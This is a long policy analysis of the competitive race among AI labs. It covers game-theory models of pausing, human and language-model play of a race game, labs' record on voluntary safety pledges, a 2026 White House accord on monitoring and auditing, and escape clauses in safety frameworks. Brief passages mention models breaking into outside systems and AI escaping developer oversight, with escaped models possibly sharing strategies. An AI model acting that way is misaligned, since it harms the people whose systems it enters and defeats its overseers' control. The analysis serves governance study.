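In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why labs that feel this way might still fail to stop. In their model, a lab that stops can never restart, but it keeps earning from the technology it already has.

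If each lab can immediately see when the other stops, both stop no later than the point where the danger of advancing begins to outweigh the gain, even for a lab whose rival has already stopped. A lab that stops there knows its rival will follow. If a stop takes a long time to detect, the lab that stops first loses ground while its rival continues, and both may prefer to race until disaster is certain. In one worked example, this can happen when detection takes more than 15 units of time on average.

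Each lab may also suspect that its rival will never stop racing. In the same example, stopping together is worth about 10 per unit of current profit, and racing forever about 1.2. If a stop takes two units of time to detect on average, a lab that sees less than about a 9 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop will race until disaster. Between 9 and 17 percent, the labs may either stop at once or never stop. Above 17 percent, two willing labs become less likely to race forever as each grows more confident that the other is willing to stop.

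In this model, faster detection can make it harder for labs to stop together. It lets each lab keep going until it sees its rival stop, and if both do this, neither stops. When each lab thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop, they can stop together if detection takes longer than about 2.3 units of time. Between 0.6 and 2.3 units they can't, because a lab loses too little by waiting to see whether its rival stops. Under 0.6 units, stopping first is safe enough that a willing lab will do it.

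That reversal does not appear in the September model, where a lab that pauses can start again and a rival that takes advantage can be punished. A delayed training run looks more like the September model because the lab can resume whenever it likes, so faster disclosure probably helps for short pauses. A lab that has cancelled its data centres or lost its researchers is closer to the earlier model.

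### People playing the race

The theory applies only if labs respond to what their rivals did last time. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested whether people do so in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Two safe players earned 1 point each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player earned 0.6.

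A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player with the most steps won 100 points, or the two split them if they tied. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

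| Maximum setback risk | Expected points each, both always safe | Expected points each, both always unsafe | Players analysed | Unsafe choices from round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 136 | 56.4% |

At a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always chose the unsafe option would expect to earn about an eighth as much as two who always chose the safe one, yet people still chose the unsafe option more than half the time. The researchers had predicted in advance that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no difference. They had also predicted that people with more appetite for risk would play differently, and this was not borne out either. They added a 10 percent group later, and it chose unsafe development more often.

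The odds of an unsafe choice did depend on the other player, and were about 2.4 times as high when the opponent had chosen unsafe development in the previous round. This kind of response can punish a cheat, and it resembles tit-for-tat, a copying strategy people often use in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. It can also keep two players stuck in unsafe development after one bad round. The researchers warn against reading the link as cause and effect, but it appeared in every version of their main analysis that included the opponent's previous choice.

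The finding in the paper's title is less well supported. Players who were ahead were less likely to play unsafe if both players had just played safe, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for their first choice. The evidence better supports the reading that players answered unsafe play with unsafe play, and that being behind may also have made unsafe play more likely.

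### Language models playing the race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. Each model played in 60 player positions against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, unsafe development made up 17 percent of GPT-5-nano's choices, 22 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's, 33 percent of Claude Opus 5's and 54 percent of GPT-5.4-nano's, which was close to the human rate of 56 percent. The rates for the three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

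The averages obscure large differences between players. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent, which is roughly the way to maximize expected points. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 12 to 15 percent of the time at every level of risk. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what humans and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, but it did little to predict what GPT-5-nano did. A lab's threat to speed up would work on a rival that played like humans or Claude Sonnet 5, but would have little effect on one that played like GPT-5-nano.

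Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using two OpenAI models. The table gives the share of unsafe choices, averaged over the three levels of risk.

| Companies in the race | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of companies in a race increased. This is only weak evidence against theories that more labs mean more danger, because other conditions changed too. The companies shared a fixed income each round, so when all of them played safe, each earned 1 point with two companies but lost 0.2 with five. The instructions were also longer for larger groups. In addition, there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size.

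It is also unclear how well language models follow the game. In a check on a different, small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17 percent of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may do better. Even so, describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested this way. Among people, measured appetite for risk was almost unrelated to how they played. The language-model results are therefore better evidence of how a model responds to its instructions than of what a company would do.

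The human results are better evidence about companies, but mostly about the direction of a response, not its size. The players were strangers who couldn't talk to each other and stood to win a few pounds. They had no boards, staff or customers, and no reputation to protect in later races. The game also lacked the shared danger that makes pacing possible in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, and companies that take such a danger seriously might be more careful than these players.

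The players also had it easier than real labs because, after every round, the screen showed them what the other company had chosen, how much risk it had built up and how far it had got. A real lab sees a rival's finished models and published policies, often months after the decisions behind them. It might respond too late when a rival cheats, or speed up in response to cheating that never happened.

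## Have labs kept the promises they signed together?

A lab that publicly promises to be careful gives its rivals a reason to be careful too, if they believe the promise. Labs have signed three large joint pledges hosted by governments since 2023, and their record on the first two gives them some idea of how likely a rival is to keep its word.

| Pledge | Who signed | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
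| White House voluntary commitments, July 2023 | 16 companies by July 2024, but not xAI | None; companies began at once | None |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | 20 companies in the end, including xAI, but not Apple or DeepSeek | A published safety framework by February 2025 | None |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, but not Microsoft or Amazon | None at first; companies agreed dates in December 2026 | None |

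### The White House commitments of 2023

The companies made eight promises to the Biden White House. They agreed to have people inside and outside the company try to make their models do dangerous things (red-teaming), and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They also agreed to protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four promises were to help people recognise AI-made audio and images, to report publicly on what models can and cannot do, to research harms to society, and to use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

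The companies said they would keep these commitments until regulation covered the same issues. The White House did not set up any way to check whether they did.

The first seven signatories limited their promises to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier". If "current" means the day a new model comes out, the promises don't cover a model that only matches a rival's best, so they bind the leading lab but not the labs catching up. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the comparison to the most advanced model each company had made itself.

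*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, scores all 16 companies on the eight promises. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the promises' own wording. A company got a point for each question if its own published documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question asked. Two of the four scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

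| Company | Signed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | 67% each |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% each |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% |
| Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% each |
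| Apple | July 2024 | 13% |

The paper gives an average score of 53 percent. The scores it lists average slightly less, so one of the lower ones is probably a misprint.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging about 17 percent. (The paper also prints 22.9 percent, but the company scores it describes fit the lower figure.) Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Nvidia and Meta, which was publicly releasing many of its weights. Only Anthropic mentioned a programme for catching insiders who might steal or leak them. Companies did next worst on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Their average score was 34 percent, and eight scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

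Every company reported what its models can do. The authors think this is because a company has to tell people what a model is good for in order to sell it. Companies averaged 92 percent on the promise about AI-made audio and images, but many got full marks because they make neither. The eight that do make them averaged 84 percent.

A zero in this study means that the company published no proof, not necessarily that it broke a promise. A company may guard its weights well and keep quiet about how, because a detailed description would help a thief. Only one of the eight promises was to publish anything. The scorers were also generous in places. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety charities, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

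A second check reached similar results. A year after the first signing, *MIT Technology Review* asked the original seven companies what they had done, and all but Inflection answered. The magazine found more progress on red-teaming and marking AI-made content than on sharing information, outside reporting and public reporting. Neither check can show how much the companies would have done without signing. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories of any future pledge publish a report after six months on what they did about each promise, partly so that outsiders can tell whether signing changed anything.

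### Seoul, and the missing documents

The Seoul commitments, made at a summit hosted by the British and South Korean governments, went further in one respect. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risk before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. However, each company set its own thresholds, and no government took responsibility for checking them.

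When METR counted in December 2025, eight signatories still had no framework, including IBM, Samsung, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Most of the eight were well behind the frontier, and some may have thought a policy on dangerous capabilities had little to do with them. But they had agreed to a deadline, and ten months after it passed they had faced no consequences for missing it.

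xAI brought a draft to Paris that applied only to future models, and said it would finish the policy within three months. It published the finished version in August 2025, more than three months late. Meanwhile, in July, it had released Grok 4, one of the strongest models of the time, without a safety report. A short report followed about six weeks later.

Two other labs gave reasons for releasing models without safety reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. It said the March release was experimental and that it publishes such documents when a model becomes generally available. When 60 British parliamentarians accused Google that August of breaking its Seoul promises, it said it was keeping them. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.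 That answer fits the wording of the 2023 commitments, because OpenAI already had more capable models.

### A newer scorecard

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades the leading companies twice a year. For its July 2026 index, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, seven researchers and governance experts assessed nine companies, using public data and information the companies supplied. They graded the companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. No company got an A in any of these areas.

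The Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun lists overall grades of C+ for Anthropic, C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, D+ for Meta, and F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. xAI fell from fourth in the previous index to seventh. Mistral, which came last, replied that the grading does not suit a company that lets people download and modify its models. Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey, so the reviewers had less information about them.

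The index covers safety practice in general, so a bad grade does not prove that a company broke a pledge. But outsiders can tell little about a company's safety practice from whether it signed, since xAI and Mistral signed at Seoul, DeepSeek did not, and all three got an F.

The reviewers also reported that the companies with the best grades were retreating from their safety commitments. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) summarises their view that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts". According to Seoul Shinmun, the four labs had said they would halt development if they found a certain level of danger, but had since weakened or dropped those red lines. The institute worries that this will pressure other companies to lower their standards. It wants binding rules, so it has an interest in showing that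 voluntary promises fail, but anyone can check its claim by comparing old and new versions of the labs' public policies.

### Competition, wording or the lack of a penalty

The labs competing most intensely have the best records on the 2023 commitments, the opposite of what one would expect if competition were the main reason for lapses. The six top scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined later. They averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent.

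That comparison favours the big labs, however. The promises suit companies that build frontier models, and some of the low scorers mostly don't train their own models. The leading labs also publish much more about themselves, and the study counted what companies published. xAI did not sign in 2023 and so has no score, but its later record shows that a frontier lab can be careless about safety documents.

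The labs kept some of their promises better than others. They did well on reporting what their models can do, which helps sales, and on red-teaming, which finds faults that would embarrass them. By July 2026 the four leading US labs had weakened the promise to stop development, the one that would hurt a lab most to keep if its rivals carried on. This pattern roughly fits the two-lab example.

The low scores for protecting weights don't fit this explanation well. Stolen weights would help a lab's competitors, so a lab under competitive pressure has strong reason to guard them. Secrecy probably explains much of the low scores.

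Vague wording makes a skipped report easier to defend. Wang and colleagues initially disagreed on almost a quarter of the answers, and they blame much of that disagreement on the ambiguity of the text. They ask, for example, what would count as "advancing privacy" well enough to satisfy the seventh promise. Google's defence of its late report depended on what counts as a release, and OpenAI's on what counts as a frontier model. With exact definitions, both companies would have had to publish a report on time or admit that they had not kept their word. But vague wording doesn't give a lab a motive to skip a report, which has to come from somewhere else, such as a wish to get a model out quickly.

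Unclear wording doesn't explain the missed deadlines either. The date for the Seoul frameworks was clear, and xAI set its own date for finishing its policy. The lack of a penalty is a better explanation, but it can't be the whole story, because the companies that published on time would not have been penalized for being late either. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their own frameworks before Seoul. They had customers, staff and officials who cared about safety, and a company like Samsung probably heard from far fewer such people.

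None of the three pledges has carried a penalty, so although the evidence can show that companies missed clear deadlines, it can't show how many would have met them under threat of a fine.

### The Accord of September 2026

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after a summer in which several labs' models had broken into outside companies' systems. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips the others use. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign, though their companies had signed both earlier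 pledges. No Chinese lab signed, although Chinese labs make the strongest open-weight models.

The agreement fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of its text, in which each company promises four layers of control:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The monitoring covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and has to ensure that models do not hack into systems or use them in unintended ways.
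- An internal team makes sure that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the monitoring works.
- An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the results, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they accepted that it may make sense over time to turn the four layers into law. Their promises apply whether or not a law requires them, and do not depend on what rivals do. As worded, the Accord is therefore a set of six unilateral commitments made on the same day.

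Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as industry self-regulation. Basu reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only a start.

The signatories have since put dates on their promises. They met the government's AI task force on 3 December, and the White House published the results that evening. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Each also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The promise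 about the board is weaker. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House statement that companies "will aim to" have the independent committee meet by the same January date.

None of these dates had arrived when the White House announced them, so the Accord doesn't yet have a record of compliance. The dates are still an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which had none. On 1 January, anyone should be able to ask each of the six companies who its auditor is and take silence as evidence that it doesn't have one.

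It will be harder to learn whether the auditor does any good. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies have no common auditor or agreed testing method, and they have not promised to publish the auditors' findings. Wang and colleagues had advised that the public should be able to verify a pledge, and the Accord is hardly better than its predecessor on this point. The companies will also write their own minimum standards, at least until their meetings produce shared ones.

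The promises due by January require little of the signatories. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that many AI developers already have internal safety teams. A harder case would come if an auditor found a serious fault in a lab's monitoring two weeks before a big release, with a rival's new model already on sale. The lab has promised to fix such a fault, but not to delay the release until it does.

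### What the Accord might change

Only Gan has so far estimated the Accord's effect with a model of the race. In his model of three competing labs, the Accord does not slow any of them down. The signatories promised nothing about speed, so each lab still gains as much from getting ahead and still puts half its computing power into making models more capable. He also expects that labs would break a voluntary pledge to go slower, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

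The audits could still make the race safer if they push labs to do more safety work. Gan does not estimate how much more labs would do, but he calculates what would happen if every lab spent a given share of its computing power on safety, starting from the 5 percent he assumes they spend today. The table compares the results under a race and under a common rule on the pace of research.

| Computing power spent on safety | Spent on capability research by racing labs | Chance of catastrophe in a race | Chance of catastrophe under a common rule |
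|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

If the audits led every lab to double its safety work, the chance of catastrophe in the race would fall by 7.5 percentage points. Racing labs lose part of the benefit of that work because safer development gives them less reason to go slowly. A common rule would cut the chance of catastrophe by 69 points with no extra safety work.

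The same thing happens if auditing makes safety research more productive instead of increasing the amount of it. If each lab learned a quarter more from the same effort and kept its old speed, the chance of catastrophe would drop from 75 to 63 percent. In the model, the labs speed up, raising capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their computing power, and the chance drops only to 66 percent.

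These figures depend on the 75 percent starting point, and the model leaves out most of what the signatories promised. Gan says the model cannot show how well monitoring and oversight work. For example, an auditor who discovers that a lab's tests are connected to the open internet may prevent a real break-in, but the table would not include that benefit.

The model may also overestimate how much labs would speed up, because its labs don't need income from customers during the race. In the last row of the table, racing labs leave no computing power for customers, which Anthropic and OpenAI could not afford for long. If real labs speed up less than Gan's do, they will keep more of the benefit of any extra safety work.

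Gan's point about speed holds even if the audits work well. If Congress made the four layers law, every lab would have to accept an auditor, but each could still decide for itself how fast to go.

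## What do safety policies say a lab will do if a rival is less careful?

The promises in the Accord do not depend on what rivals do, but several of the same companies had already given themselves more flexibility in their own safety frameworks. Some frameworks contain an escape clause that lets the lab lower its safeguards if a rival is less careful. Others have a similar effect because they count only the risk a model adds to what rivals' models already make possible.

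*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the London nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines the thirteen frameworks that existed in October 2025. At least six companies measured marginal risk partly against competitors' models: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic, which has since replaced its clause. xAI also had a framework but is not among the six.

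### Where a rival's model enters the decision

A rival's model can affect a lab's judgment of whether its own model has crossed a capability threshold, or of what safeguards that model needs.

| Company and date of wording | What a rival's model can change | How |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The safeguards a High or Critical model needs | OpenAI may lower them if a rival has a similar model without comparable safeguards |
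| Google, September 2025 | How well Google protects a model against theft | Google may adjust the level if equally capable public models have weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a model counts as Critical | It counts only if the threat would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Whether a model has a dangerous capability, and at what level | Microsoft considers what the model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
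| Amazon, February 2025 | Whether a model crosses a threshold | Amazon asks what the model adds to public research and existing tools, which may include other models |

Passages about rivals are fairly new in safety policies. OpenAI's 2023 framework and Google's May 2024 framework did not compare the company's models with competitors' models. In February 2025, Google added that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks that month, when the Seoul deadline fell, and OpenAI published a revised framework in April.

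Google partly retreated in September 2025, when it removed the sentence about adoption but still wrote that some protections do society much less good unless the whole industry applies them. It tightened its policy further in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of that update, reports that Google raised its security standard for misuse risks to add protection against insiders and well-funded criminal or other non-state groups. The analysis also finds that Google still relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

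Suppose Meta and a rival release equally capable models in the same week, and either model could help someone carry out an attack. Under a literal reading of Meta's wording, neither model is Critical, because the attacker could have used the other one, even though the two companies together made the attack possible. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

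OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline avoids this problem, so a careless rival can only change what OpenAI requires of a High model.

### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most detailed escape clause of the five. It applies when another developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability and does not use safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower its own safeguards for that type of danger, on four conditions:

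- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
- It judges that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

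OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom. It limits OpenAI only loosely, because safeguards slightly better than a careless rival's could still be poor.

OpenAI's escape clause may also apply to more than the safeguards on a released model. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development if a model reaches the Critical level before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI lists that halt among its safeguard guidelines, and the escape clause covers Critical models. So OpenAI could arguably loosen the halt in response to a careless rival, if OpenAI met the clause's four conditions.

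OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it advises on whether a model's safeguards are good enough. This step doesn't require OpenAI to stay ahead of the rival or announce that the rival influenced the decision. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases, though it may shorten or redact it.

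A lab rarely needs a formal exception to a vague standard, because it can reinterpret the standard instead. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review from the time, argues that the framework's sections on safeguards do not set a level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI may change this clause. It announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI had apparently not published a replacement by early December.

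### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made a different promise about its rivals. It worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety, so it said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

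An escape clause makes it easier for a lab to continue development when a rival is careless. The Charter promise would demand the most of OpenAI when a rival was careful, because OpenAI would have to give up the race to it. In Gan's model, most of the pressure to hurry comes from the contest for leadership, and two labs that merged their efforts would no longer be competing with each other.

The promise was always hard to trigger, though. OpenAI would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious, close to building AGI, and ahead. Even if OpenAI's leaders thought Anthropic had a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years, they could say that OpenAI's chances were just as good, so Anthropic was not about to get there first. When several labs are nearly level, each can say this about the others.

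In April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles without the promise, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. The closest equivalent is in *Our principles*, where Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is a prediction with no trigger, and it does not require OpenAI to stop competing.

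OpenAI has not clearly withdrawn the old promise either. The Charter was still on its website in late June 2026 with the clause intact, although earlier that month OpenAI (2026) had named the new principles in its public policy agenda as the ones that guide its work. Altman wrote that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change, but the same document does not mention the promise to stop and assist or explain its absence. OpenAI has never visibly had to give anything up to keep the promise, so its record is little evidence of what it would have done if a rival had met the condition.

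### The argument for lowering safeguards

The case for an escape clause is clearest for misuse. Suppose 100 people a year ask a lab's model for help with a weapon, and its filter stops 90 of them. Then a rival releases an equally capable model with no filter. If 80 percent of those 90 turn to the rival, 72 get help there and only 18 go without. The filter costs the lab as much as before but prevents only a fifth as much harm.

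Filters block some legitimate customers, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. A lab could use that computing power for better models or safety research. The lab could also argue that customers who leave because of its filters will go to the careless rival, which would then have more money to build the next dangerous model.

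Williams and colleagues accept that measuring marginal risk is sensible in general, but they object to using a competitor as the baseline, which they call unusual. They doubt that a regulator would let an airline lower its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulators do make comparisons, but they require a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The closest parallel to the labs' reasoning may be research on viruses, where one more laboratory working on a virus that many already study adds fairly little risk. Regulators supervise those laboratories much more strictly than they supervise AI companies.

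In the numerical example, the filter still reduces the number of people who get help, despite the rival's model. If the lab removes it, that number rises from 82 to 100, an increase of about a fifth. OpenAI has not published a figure for what it considers a "meaningful" increase, so whether this one qualifies is for OpenAI to judge.

### Judging the rival

Before using a clause like OpenAI's, a lab has to establish that the rival's model is dangerous. This is hard even with its own models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not yet tell whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. For a competitor's model, a lab may have to rely on press releases and published test results, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different methods.

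Treating a doubtful case as dangerous is cautious when a lab tests its own model, because a mistake adds protections the model did not need. It is reckless when a lab judges a rival's model to justify using an escape clause, because a mistake may lead the lab to remove protections its own model does need. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation partly addresses this problem, although OpenAI does not say what would count as confirmation.

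The lab also has to judge whether the rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret because describing them would help attackers. A tester who gets a dangerous answer from a rival's chatbot may conclude that it has no safeguards, even if the rival monitors conversations and bans the user an hour later. OpenAI counts this kind of monitoring as a safeguard. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to evaluate even their own safeguards, so they are unlikely to compare them reliably with a rival's.

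Open-weight models are easier to judge because a lab can run them on its own computers and see how they behave without a company's monitoring. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to let companies take open models into account when deciding how well to protect their own models against theft. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the code allows the same reasoning for safeguards against misuse.

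### What happens to the total risk

Even a lab that judges its rival correctly still has to work out what its own change would do. Williams and colleagues identify conditions under which lowering safeguards to a rival's level would leave the total risk of misuse unchanged, assuming the two models are equally capable:

- Attackers know about the rival's model. The authors consider this questionable, because many people may not realise that a model can help them. An attacker might try only the best-known chatbot, so the policies of a famous lab could matter more than those of an obscure one.
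- Attackers can switch to it easily. This is also questionable. Switching is probably cheap in most cases, but running an open-weight model takes computing power and some skill.
- Attackers gain nothing by using both models together. The authors think this unlikely to hold, because one model may be strong where the other is weak.

In the example above, the first two conditions determine how many people turn to the rival. If everyone knew about the rival's model and could use it easily, the filter would prevent nothing. If only half turned to it, removing the filter would let 45 more people get help.

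Other dangers fall on a chatbot's own users and do not depend on an attacker choosing between models. For example, a chatbot may give bad medical advice or encourage a suicidal user. If a lab with a hundred million users weakens its protections because a smaller rival has done so, it exposes those users to a danger that most of them did not face before.

The argument for escape clauses is weakest for loss of control, where an AI system escapes its developer's oversight and acts against human interests. Suppose a careless rival's model has a 1 percent chance of causing such a disaster and a careful lab's model has a 0.1 percent chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

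1 − (0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 1.1 percent

If the careful lab drops its safeguards to the rival's level, this becomes

1 − (0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 2.0 percent

If the careful lab relaxed its safeguards to match its rival's, it would nearly double the total risk. Its safeguards are just as useful when the rival is careless, because its own model could escape whichever model people choose to use. With ten models that each carry an independent 1 percent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.6 percent.

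Real risks may not be independent. Labs train their models in similar ways, and if the same flaw would make both models fail in the same circumstances, the total risk could stay nearer 1 percent. But Williams and colleagues also point out that several escaped models might exchange code and strategies or make each other's behaviour worse, which would push the total above 2 percent.

An escape clause therefore makes more sense in a race like Tan's, where holding back prevents no harm, than in the two-lab example, where every careless lab adds danger. Misuse can come fairly close to Tan's case if attackers can easily switch to another lab's model. However, OpenAI's clause applies in the same terms to biological and chemical weapons, to cyberattacks, and to AI self-improvement, which OpenAI warns could threaten human control of the AI.

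### One defector, or many small steps

Suppose five labs rate their safeguards on a scale from 0 to 100, and all of them are at 90. One falls behind and drops to 40 to release its model sooner. If the other four have clauses that any competitor can trigger, that one drop may give all four grounds to lower their safeguards at once. Williams and colleagues warn that this lets the least responsible company set the standard for the industry.

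OpenAI's fourth condition would stop it at 41. If every lab had the same condition, none could undercut the defector and start another round, so the fall would end there. But 41 is still far below 90, and the labs would stay higher only if they judged that falling so far would meaningfully increase the risk.

Standards can also fall when every lab follows its own rule. If each lab accepts changes that raise total risk by no more than 5 percent, which it considers too small to matter, ten such changes across the industry can raise the total by up to 63 percent (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). This happens because each lab compares its change with a level of risk that earlier changes have already raised. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and in June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own association, had already warned of "risk creep" from the same cause.

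Labs could prevent much of this by measuring each change from a fixed date, as OpenAI does when it compares a model's abilities with the tools available in 2021. Under its escape clause, OpenAI would instead compare the risk after the change with the risk a careless rival has already created.

### A disclosed clause or a silent breach

A defender of these clauses can reply that labs will face pressure to lower their safeguards whether or not they have a clause. A lab with an absolute promise might quietly accept a weaker filter if it were losing customers to a rival's unprotected model, and outsiders would learn of it late or never. OpenAI's clause would require the lab to check the facts, announce the change and defend it. Critics would then have something specific to dispute, and governments would learn that a dangerous model was on sale.

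A clause published in advance might even deter a rival, because a lab gains less from a shortcut if it expects others to match it, much as in the repeated games. The threat is strange, however, because a lab carries it out partly by exposing the public to more danger. The threat also does little to deter a company that would release an unprotected model anyway, such as one that publishes its weights as a matter of principle.

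The reply works much better for OpenAI's clause than for the others, because it depends on the lab having to announce what it is doing. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make no promise to do so in the passages that Williams and colleagues quote. Under Meta's wording there might be nothing to announce, because its reviewers could find that a model does not uniquely enable an attack, and the stricter requirements would never apply.

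No lab appears to have publicly invoked one of these clauses. This is some evidence that OpenAI has not used its clause, because its framework requires it to announce doing so. It is much weaker evidence about the other four companies, because a rival's model could have influenced a rating or a security decision without anyone outside the company knowing.

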